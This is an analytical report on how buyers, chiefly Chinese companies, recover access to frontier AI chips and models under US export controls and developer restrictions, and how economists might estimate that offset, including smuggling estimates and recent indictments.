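# Substitution and Leakage When Access to Frontier AI Inputs Is Rationed

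## What is rationed and how buyers get around it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to build these models and more to run them for users. Since October 2022 the US government has limited who may buy the fastest of these chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. AI companies also limit who may use their strongest models. A cap is any such limit, whether a ban, a quota, a licence requirement or a restricted release. The capped buyer is the person, company or country whose access it limits.

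Buyers who face a cap rarely go without. Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips, rented chips in other countries and made do with slower ones that US rules still allowed. The number of chips a rule forbids is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power buyers lose. US policy towards China provides the most public evidence on how large the difference is.

### Chips, computing power and models

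An AI chip performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers use these chips first for training, the long computation that sets a model's numerical parameters (its weights), and then for inference, running the finished model to answer requests. Few companies can supply them. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei) that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity.

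Buyers have even fewer suppliers to choose from further up the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, and for the most advanced generations it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and the Dutch government has blocked their export to China. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, this should in principle keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) described Huawei's AI chips as wholly dependent on HBM imports from South Korea.

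Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government claims authority over certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment. Officials used the rule in 2020 against any firm making chips for Huawei with US tools, and later extended it to advanced chips in general (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025).

Buyers can use chips without owning them by renting them from cloud companies, whose data centres can be on another continent. This makes it hard to measure who has access to how much computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives a similar split based on customs records, with 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10% in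 China, including Chinese-made chips. Both sources count chips by location, so those a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre count towards Malaysia's share.

The finished model is also an input, since most buyers want to use a strong model rather than build one. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers sells access through an app or a programming interface, and can cut off any customer. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights are published. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter these models, and nobody can recall them after release.

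### Two units of computing power

AI chips differ so much in speed that researchers convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Using fewer bits, or binary digits, to store each number makes arithmetic faster but less precise.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e.

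US export rules use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A chip usually does half as many operations when the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP hardly changes with bit length. Dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 therefore gives a fair estimate in H100e.

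Both units measure a chip's rated speed, which can understate or overstate its performance in use. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese buyers took about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference. The units probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) says these chips perform below their specifications because their software is prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters.

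### Kinds of cap

The simplest cap on hardware is a performance threshold, which requires a licence for any chip faster than a stated speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, introduced one for AI chips going to China in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It cited China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. From October 2022 exporters needed a licence, and officials were to refuse most applications by default.

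*GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) gives the two parts of the threshold as a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for moving data between chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both, as Nvidia's A100 and H100 did. Nvidia then cut the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second, left the arithmetic speed roughly unchanged, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

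A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by making processing speed the main test. From 17 November 2023, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. For slower chips, the revision added a test of performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area. Without it, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips. One of the new bands that Chiao lists begins at 2,400 TPP, just above the roughly 2,370 of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20.

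| Chip | H100e per chip | Approximate TPP | First US licence requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 | October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 15,800 | October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 0.32 | 5,000 | Autumn 2023 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1 | 15,800 | Autumn 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 2,370 | April 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 12,100 | None (made for the Chinese market) |

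The H100e values in the table follow from the chip counts and totals that ChinaTalk gives, and the TPP values from multiplying by 15,800.

A quota, by contrast, lets a country buy even the fastest chips, up to a total. The one worked-out example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published in January 2025. The rule sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 partner countries could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under a near-total ban. Every other country, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Goujon and colleagues translate this into roughly 50,000 H100s, which works out to 15,800 TPP per chip. Because the quota counted TPP, a country that chose faster chips would have received fewer of them. Nvidia's later B200 is about 2.5 times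 as fast as an H100, so the same allocation would have covered about 20,000 B200s.

Licensing officials would have reviewed applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its allocation, then refused any beyond it, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A government could have doubled its country's allocation by giving Washington satisfactory security commitments. Even the doubled allocation was modest compared with the computing fleet of a single US company, xAI, which had 150,000 H100s and 80,000 faster chips in June 2025, by the Institute for Progress' count.

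The quota also had large exemptions. Chips below the performance threshold, including the H20, did not count towards it. Nor did chips that cloud companies vetted by the US government installed in middle-tier countries, though these companies faced separate limits. A vetted US company could place no more than 7% of its worldwide computing power in any one such country. For vetted companies based in the middle tier, the ceiling in a single country rose from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

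The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before the deadline the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule is therefore useful for seeing how a quota is built, but it offers no evidence of how buyers behave under one.

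AI companies impose caps without any government order. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by owners from unsupported countries. A developer can go further and release a model only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Nearly everyone is then a capped buyer, including most of the developer's own customers.

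### The US rules by date

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for the fastest AI chips going to China |
| November 2023 | Wider thresholds; licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM for China |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which officials abandoned in May |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, with approvals from that summer |
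| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for some faster chips, which opened the way to H200 licences |
| November 2026 | Licence requirement for supplying chips to data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The entries up to 2025 largely follow the Congressional Research Service. Those for 2026 are based on Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

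### Routes around a cap

Buyers can get around a cap through leakage, where they obtain the restricted input anyway, or through substitution, where they turn to something the cap does not cover.

Smuggling is the most obvious form of leakage. It begins with diversion, when someone moves chips out of a lawful supply chain to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. In a typical scheme, a company in a third country orders servers as if for its own use, and brokers send them on to China. Exporting controlled chips this way has violated US law since October 2022. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling the chips inside China is not illegal, and sellers there look for customers fairly openly.

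A capped buyer can rent the same chips abroad and use them without moving them across a border. This was lawful for most of the period, and in April 2026 Epoch AI still described it as generally permitted, subject to checks against sanctions lists and to bans on certain end uses. Since November 2023, US rules have required the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to get a licence to buy controlled chips. BIS reaffirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But those subsidiaries could generally rent the chips from an American or Singaporean owner. Whether every past arrangement was lawful is now in dispute, because BIS made assertions about earlier deployments in its November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

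Buyers can substitute either weaker chips that are permitted for export or domestic chips, above all Huawei's Ascend series. The A800 and H800 were legal exports until autumn 2023, and the H20 was legal until April 2025 and then again under licence. The H800 was not weaker in every respect, since it matched the H100 in arithmetic. Chinese companies may lawfully buy Ascend chips at home, but the Congressional Research Service reports that in May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed them in violation of US controls and warned that using them would also be a violation.

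All four routes are substantial. ChinaTalk's central estimates are about 400,000 H100e of chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally after October 2022, 452,000 of smuggled chips, 904,000 of domestic chips and just over a million rented abroad. The smuggling and rental estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for smuggled chips runs from under 200,000 to more than 1.3 million.

Two more routes use models. The first is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, without needing the stronger model's weights. A capped buyer who distils a restricted model combines leakage with substitution, because it has to obtain access the supplier meant to deny and ends up with its own model, which the supplier cannot switch off. The legal barrier is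 mainly contractual. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, whereas the export rules in the table above concern chips, and the model controls in the Diffusion Rule applied only to weights.

The last route is to wait until another supplier offers an equal model, which breaks no rule. OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known model trained to reason step by step before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Goujon and colleagues judged comparable to o1. DeepSeek published R1's weights and charged roughly 4% of OpenAI's price for access through its own service. Anyone shut out of o1 had waited four months. This wait is the capability lag, the time from the first model at a given level of ability to the first one that a capped buyer can build or use at that level. Waiting still leaves the buyer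 behind the frontier. OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 appeared.

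## Defining the quantity to estimate

The offset rate is the share of a cap's intended cut that buyers recover by other means. An analyst starts from the baseline, which is what the capped buyer would have obtained with no cap, and subtracts what the cap still permits. The result is the cut, the amount buyers would have lost if nobody had responded. The offset rate divides leakage and substitution by that amount:

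Offset rate = (leakage + substitution) ÷ (baseline − what the cap permits)

Suppose companies in one country would have bought 1,000 chips in a year, and a cap cuts that by 800, to 200. Smugglers bring in 150 chips, companies rent another 250 abroad, and domestic factories sell 100 more than they would have sold without the cap. Buyers have recovered 500 of the 800, an offset rate of 62.5%. They have access to 700 chips instead of 1,000, a 30% reduction.

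It is easy to mistake one of these percentages for the other. They are linked as follows:

Fall in access = (1 − offset rate) × (cut ÷ baseline)

In the example, that is 0.375 × 0.8, or 0.3. A generous cap can have an offset rate of zero and still barely reduce access. If it permits 950 of 1,000 chips and nobody evades it, access falls by only 5%.

So far every chip counts as equally useful, which is rarely true. The owner of a rented chip can end the contract, and a domestic chip may be harder to program. Analysts can allow for this by giving each route a weight below one.

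| Route | Units | Weight | Weighted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | 150 | 1.0 | 150 |
| Chips rented abroad | 250 | 0.9 | 225 |
| Extra domestic chips | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Total | 500 | | 435 |
| Share of the 800-unit cut | 62.5% | | 54.4% |

With these weights, access falls by 36.5% instead of 30%. The weights are illustrative, and realistic ones would depend on what buyers do with the chips. Nvidia's H20 has slow arithmetic but fast memory, so it would get a low weight for training and a much higher one for inference. A single offset rate for "computing power" can therefore combine two quite different rates, one for training and one for inference.

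Climate economists use a similar ratio. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its Fourth Assessment Report (2007), defined carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action, divided by the reduction inside them. A steel mill that moves abroad to avoid a carbon price adds to the numerator. Their "leakage" also covers what this report calls substitution. Their denominator is the reduction that the acting countries achieve, whereas the offset rate divides by a cut that nobody observes. Climate economists also need no weights for location, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, while a chip in a foreign data centre is not quite equivalent to one at home.

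### Choosing what to count

Because chips last for several years, the offset rate can be measured for one year's purchases or for everything bought since the cap began, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose a cap cuts purchases by 800 chips every year, and buyers recover 200 in the first year, 400 in the second and 600 in the third. The offset rate is 75% for the third year but 50% over all three years, because buyers have recovered 1,200 of 2,400 chips. The yearly rate better indicates whether evasion is getting easier, but the cumulative rate matters more for whether a company can assemble enough chips for a large training run.

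Rental complicates this because the renter pays for hours of use rather than for chips. Renting 500 chips for six months provides as much computing as owning 250 for a year, so an analyst who adds all 500 to a count of purchased chips doubles the rental's contribution.

An estimate can also count either the chips that Chinese companies own or all the chips they have access to, including those they rent in Malaysia. Access is usually more relevant, because a model trained on rented chips is no weaker than one trained on owned chips. Ownership matters if the supplier might later end the rental.

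Counting access also requires deciding who the capped buyer is. When a Chinese start-up rents smuggled chips from a Chinese cloud company, the start-up gains computing power, but the country gains none beyond the smuggled chips, so an estimate for China as a whole must count those chips only once.

Analysts can count weaker chips that the rules allow either as substitution, as the terms used here do, or as part of what the cap permits. The choice changes the offset rate. Suppose 100 of the 500 recovered units in the example were weaker permitted chips. Counting them as part of what the cap permits leaves 400 units recovered out of a cut of 700, or 57%. Buyers have 700 chips in total either way, which is a good reason to report the fall in access alongside the offset rate.

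### The baseline problem

Nobody can observe the baseline, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table below keeps the 200 permitted and 500 recovered chips from the example and changes only the baseline.

| Baseline | Cut | Offset rate | Fall in access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 600 | 83% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 62.5% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 1,300 | 38% | 53% |

The simplest baseline is what buyers obtained before the cap, but demand may have changed since. ChinaTalk, drawing on two Chinese press investigations, describes a rush into general-purpose AI models in China in 2023 that sharply raised demand for training chips, followed by a slowdown in 2024 as many companies gave up. Purchases from before October 2022 would therefore understate what Chinese companies wanted in 2023, and extending the 2023 trend would probably overstate what they wanted in 2024.

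Economists often estimate a baseline from a comparison group. In a difference-in-differences design, they measure how purchases of restricted goods changed after a ban, then subtract the change in purchases of similar goods that the ban did not cover. The difference is their estimate of the ban's effect. This is hard to do for AI chips because the US rules cover nearly every leading chip, and few countries resemble China closely enough to show what it would have bought without the rules.

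A related mistake is to count every domestic chip as a consequence of the cap. In the example, domestic factories sold 100 extra chips. If they sold 250 in total, they would have sold 150 without the cap, and counting all 250 would raise the offset rate from 62.5% to 81%. According to ChinaTalk, press reports suggest that 85% of the computing infrastructure that China Mobile built in 2024 relied on domestic chips. But China Mobile is a state-owned telephone company and might have favoured Chinese suppliers under any US policy. Rental needs the same correction, because a Chinese company with customers in South-East Asia would have rented some servers there anyway.

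A large smuggled total doesn't by itself prove that a cap has failed, because the size of the cut matters too. Smuggled chips equivalent to 450,000 H100s would offset 90% of a cut of 500,000, but 9% of a cut of five million.

### What prices reveal

Prices offer evidence that does not depend on counting hidden shipments. A smuggler will sell only at a price that covers the chip, the cost of moving it and the expected cost of punishment. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 where its sale is lawful, and brokers and transport add $3,000. Officials seize one chip in ten, and each seizure brings a $30,000 penalty. Each attempt then costs an average of $36,000, including $3,000 in expected penalties. The smuggler gets paid for only nine chips in ten, so the break-even price is $36,000 ÷ 0.9, or $40,000, which is one-third above the lawful price.

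Competition between smugglers pushes the price down towards that level. If only a few people have the necessary contacts, they can charge more, up to what the buyer would pay for the next-best option, such as renting abroad. The price gap therefore includes both the cost of evasion and the smuggler's profit. A wider gap after a crackdown may mean that the restricted chip has become harder to get, but higher demand can also widen it.

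Even with an accurate price gap, an analyst needs to know how strongly either supply or demand responds to price to calculate the offset rate. A cap raises the price until the extra supply from other routes and the purchases buyers forgo add up to the cut. In the example, suppose each 1% rise in price brings in 10 more chips from other routes and makes buyers forgo 6. The price has to rise by 50%, which yields 500 replacement chips and 300 forgone ones, so the offset rate is 10 ÷ (10 + 6), or 62.5%. If each 1% rise instead brings in only 2 chips and makes buyers forgo 14, the price still rises by 50%, but the offset rate is 12.5%. Both cases assume that these responses stay constant as the price rises and that all chips sell at a single price.

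There is little public evidence on chip prices in China. ChinaTalk relays an account from a planner at a leading Chinese technology company, who said in August 2023 that the firm had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices that year and had even bought up scattered stock from small distributors. The purchases included A800s and H800s, which were still legal exports at the time, so the risk of punishment for evading the cap cannot explain the markup on those chips. Panic buying and the rush to train models presumably explain much of it.

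By 2024 the price of an H100 in China had fallen well below its earlier peak, to between about $23,000 and $30,000, according to TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs, cheaper than the US*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The fall shows that H100s had become easier to get, but we can't tell how much of the markup remained without a US price for the same model and date.

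According to the same report, small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, while a similar server in the United States cost about $10. If the cap had made computing power scarce in China, the Chinese price should have been higher. TweakTown attributes the low prices to the easy availability of banned chips.

ChinaTalk points to a different cause, idle chips. One Chinese outlet estimated that customers used about a third of the chip time that China's AI computing centres offered in the first half of 2024, or 560 million of 1.7 billion card-hours (a card-hour is one chip available for one hour). Companies and local governments had bought chips expecting to profit from owning them, but many lacked the skills to run them. Some put their chips in places with little demand. Others owned 10,000 chips but spread them over several sites, so nobody could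 use them together to train one large model.

Idle chips push rents down because their owners have already paid for them. An owner gains from any rent above the cost of electricity and upkeep, even one too low to justify buying the chip. Rents therefore reflect current spare capacity, while purchase prices also reflect what buyers expect to need later.

The rental prices suggest that China was not short of every kind of computing power in 2024. But they provide little evidence about the supply of large, well-connected clusters of newer chips, which an eight-chip A100 server cannot replace. ChinaTalk describes a surplus of low-quality computing power and a shortage of high-quality computing power, and notes that DeepSeek's chief executive repeatedly complained of having too little.

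Trade records on Russia provide much better price data. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of many goods to Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that these governments consider critical to Russian weapons production, such as microchips and machine tools. In 2025 Russia paid China a premium of roughly 300% over what China's other customers paid, or about four times the price. But the premium Russia paid across all its suppliers, relative to the world price, was below 50% for most of the war. The choice of comparison accounts for the difference between the two figures.

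Changes in quality can also distort average prices. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reports that, before the war, Russia's imports from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost 78% more on average than those from other countries. When Russian buyers switched to cheaper and probably worse goods, the average price understated what they had lost. For a given product and country of origin, Emlinger and Lefebvre found that prices rose 13% on average, and 122% for strategic products. Higher transport and insurance costs explained only about 3 percentage points of the average rise. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the rest to suppliers raising their margins because they faced less competition.

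Prices also affect any estimate that measures replacement in money. Fortune (2025) reports research from the Bank of Finland showing that the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024, while the quantity fell by 13%. Measured by spending, China had more than replaced its earlier sales, even though it was sending Russia fewer bearings.

### What studies of other export bans measured

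Economists have studied several export bans with better data than exist for AI chips. None of these studies measured an offset rate exactly as defined here, but some came close.

The nearest equivalent is Emlinger and Lefebvre's compensation rate. For each of 4,646 products, they compared the fall in Russia's imports from sanctioning countries between 2021 and 2023 with the rise in its imports from other countries. A rate of 100% means that other countries fully replaced the loss. They found full replacement for 37% of sanctioned products and 73% of strategic ones. These are shares of product categories rather than of trade, so a minor component counts as much as a major one. Many strategic products had rates far above 100%. Sanctions are unlikely to have increased Russia's supply, so the better explanation is that the war raised demand and made 2021 too low a baseline. Another reason for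 caution is that other countries also fully replaced the loss for 33% of unsanctioned products, probably because many Western companies left Russia voluntarily.

Risinger and Hilgenstock reached a much less favourable result for Russia than Emlinger and Lefebvre, who concluded that Russia had increased its spending on strategic products. Risinger and Hilgenstock studied 50 types of goods from the same official list that Emlinger and Lefebvre used to define those products, and found that the total value of imports fell by more than half for an extended period. Counting product categories instead of dollars explains part of the difference, but not the disagreement about total spending.

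The records they used may matter more. Risinger and Hilgenstock used the exports to Russia that its trading partners reported. They had no figures from the United Arab Emirates and incomplete ones from Hong Kong, but estimate that they captured 97% to 98% of Russia's imports. Emlinger and Lefebvre also had Russian customs declarations. Sellers who fear sanctions have reason to hide their exports, and if they do, an estimate based on exporters' records would understate the offset.

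In *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) looked for rerouted goods in monthly exports from the European Union and Britain between 2017 and 2023. Their triple-difference design compared sanctioned goods with other goods, the months before sanctions with those after, and particular destinations with the rest of the world. Exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 25% to 45% relative to other goods. New routes appeared within two to four months. Around half of the unexplained trade never arrived in the country named on the export documents, and the most likely explanation is that it stayed in Russia on the way.

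Even so, rerouting goods through these three countries replaced only about 10% of the lost direct exports to Russia. That figure excludes sales by China, Turkey and other neutral countries of their own goods, which replaced more. The share also varied widely by product, and for more than 450 product lines rerouting replaced over half of the lost exports. Similarly, the offset rate for chips could be low overall but high for a single critical component.

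Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, found that Russian imports of sanctioned goods from the sanctioning countries fell by 55%. This is the direct loss before any replacement, so it helps estimate the cut in supply but not how much of it is replaced.

Two studies of US controls on China are closer to the case of AI chips. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined a 2007 rule that restricted exports of civilian goods with military uses. US officials had proposed to control 77 product categories and then dropped 18 of them, so the researchers could compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their total imports of those goods fell by 55.4%.

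These two numbers put a ceiling on replacement by foreign suppliers. If the firms had previously bought everything from the United States, they would have lost 89.5 of every 100 units and ended up 55.4 short, so other countries would have replaced 34.1 units, or 38% of the loss. If the United States had supplied a smaller share, the replacement rate would be lower. This calculation assumes each percentage is relative to its own average before the rule. The ceiling leaves out goods made in China, which do not appear in import records. It also may not apply to easily replaced goods, because officials considered foreign availability when they chose which categories to drop.

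Domestic replacement probably grew with time. Liu and colleagues found that affected firms raised research spending by 49.1%, and that patent applications related to the controlled goods more than quadrupled among their Chinese suppliers. Patent applications do not measure production, but an offset rate measured in the first year of a ban is likely to miss much of this response.

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied what happened when the US government placed individual Chinese companies on its export control lists. They used a database of suppliers and customers to compare affected firms with similar unaffected ones for three years before and after each listing. The listed companies lost US suppliers and added Chinese ones, but their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. That result is consistent with complete substitution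 but does not establish it, because a count of suppliers does not measure how much each one sold or how good the product was. Revenues also rose at non-US companies that already sold to the listed firms, which suggests that the listed firms bought more from existing suppliers too.

Crosignani and colleagues also found that US suppliers retreated further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, possibly because they feared those customers would pass goods on. A cap can therefore reduce lawful sales below the level it permits. If sellers in the worked example delivered only 150 of the 200 permitted chips, buyers would end up with 650, but the offset rate would still be 62.5%. The retreat cost affected suppliers about $130 billion in combined market value, as their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% relative to what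 market movements predicted.

### Formal models

Few formal models deal with export controls on AI chips, and none of the better-known trade models yields an offset rate for them. *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) uses the model closest in structure, a three-country trade model that includes loopholes, workarounds and government countermeasures. In its simulations, secondary sanctions, which penalise companies in third countries for supplying the target, substantially impeded Russia's imports of critical technology.

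Most models of US controls on China estimate effects on innovation or national welfare. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) estimated such a model using data on trade and patent citations. They found that the controls slow technological progress in China, because less knowledge flows in, and in the United States, because companies do less research. A 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, cited by Crosignani and colleagues, covers semiconductors in general and suggests that comprehensive restrictions could leave the country imposing them better off.

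A model of AI chip controls would have to include how much more smugglers, foreign data centres and Chinese chipmakers supply when chip prices rise. There is almost no public data on these responses. For now, analysts have to estimate the quantity supplied through each route directly and use prices as a check.

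## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Smugglers do not report their sales, so researchers have to extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors uncover. Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

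Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The diversion estimate is based on chips that left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate is based on the brokers and shops that sell smuggled chips inside China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree. Both come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total, producing a range of estimates.

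### From known cases to a total

The diversion estimate begins with a database of a dozen alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which Epoch AI compiled from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts it knew had failed. The cases involve about 157,000 chips in total, or 282,000 H100e. The second number is larger because many of the chips are Nvidia B200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. In the largest case, for example, Epoch AI assumes that half of the 80,000 chips were B200s, which gives 40,000 × 2.5 + 40,000 × 1 = 140,000 H100e.

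That case concerns servers from Supermicro, a US manufacturer. The second-largest concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. These two account for about 252,000 H100e, or 89% of the total. The other ten are far smaller, and one, involving a college student, covers six chips.

Epoch AI then reduced its estimate for two reasons. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it assumed that about 80% of the reported volume is accurate (90% interval 61% to 94%). Some chips may also have left the lawful supply chain without reaching China, so it assumed that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips got there.

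Finally, it divided the result by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled computing power that appears in public cases. The table shows these steps using the middle of each range.

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy adjustment | 153,000 |
| Divided by a 25% detection rate | 612,000 |

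Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a somewhat lower median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input, and nobody can measure it without already knowing the total number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on estimated detection rates of about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. Epoch AI expected a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments, which is much easier than seizing a shipment in transit.

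There are also reasons to expect a low rate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the US export control agency as short of money. Smugglers probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice the $55 million a year the agency had for enforcement.

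Epoch AI's median estimate of 530,000 H100e depends heavily on the detection rate. At a rate of 25%, it implies that about 132,000 H100e of discovered smuggling remained after the two reductions. Dividing that amount by other detection rates gives very different totals.

| Detection rate | Diversion estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,325,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 221,000 |
| 80% | 166,000 |

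The table includes 60% because Epoch AI's report gives two different ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote's numbers better match a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution common in such models. Its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5% for 10% and 60% but 28% for 10% and 80%. The footnote may therefore describe the model's actual setting, although Epoch AI uses 80% again in its conclusion. The discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate and barely changes its median.

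A fixed detection rate also makes the estimate jump whenever investigators find more chips. At 25%, every newly discovered H100e adds four to the total. But the earlier estimate already counted some of these chips as undetected, and investigators have now found a larger share of the smuggling. An analyst should therefore raise the detection rate too, but there is no obvious way to decide by how much.

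This problem has already affected ChinaTalk's simulation, which put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100e before news of the Supermicro case and 312,000 afterwards. The estimate rose because researchers had learned more, although the number of chips in China had not changed.

### What the two largest cases establish

Two cases supply most of the evidence, so their details matter. According to *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026), US prosecutors first charged two former Supermicro officials in March 2026. They were Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a citizen of Taiwan who managed its office there. Prosecutors alleged that the two had helped sell servers to an intermediary that passed many of them on to China.

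The indictment contains three different claims about volume, although press coverage usually gives a single figure of $2.5 billion. The H100e figures below all assume the same mix of chips.

| Claim | Value | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Servers sold to the intermediary | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| "Most" of the servers went on to China | At least $1.25 billion | At least 70,000 |
| Servers that reached China in April and May 2025 | $510 million | 29,000 |

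As Epoch AI points out, the $510 million is the only amount that prosecutors explicitly said had arrived in China. Counting only those servers would reduce Epoch AI's diversion estimate by about 40%, to roughly 320,000 H100e. That is probably too cautious, because the $510 million covers only two months of a longer scheme. Epoch AI's range of half to all of the $2.5 billion is based on the word "most". Even the $510 million is an allegation that no court has confirmed.

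On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a third defendant, Shuwei Shao. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* describes him as the head of a Chinese electronics company. Each man faces three counts, for conspiring to violate export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026).

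The new indictment also means that the database may count some chips twice. Epoch AI had treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, because the intermediary in the first indictment appeared to be a different company and Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that the three men sent servers to China for "Megaspeed and other customers", in Faisal's words.

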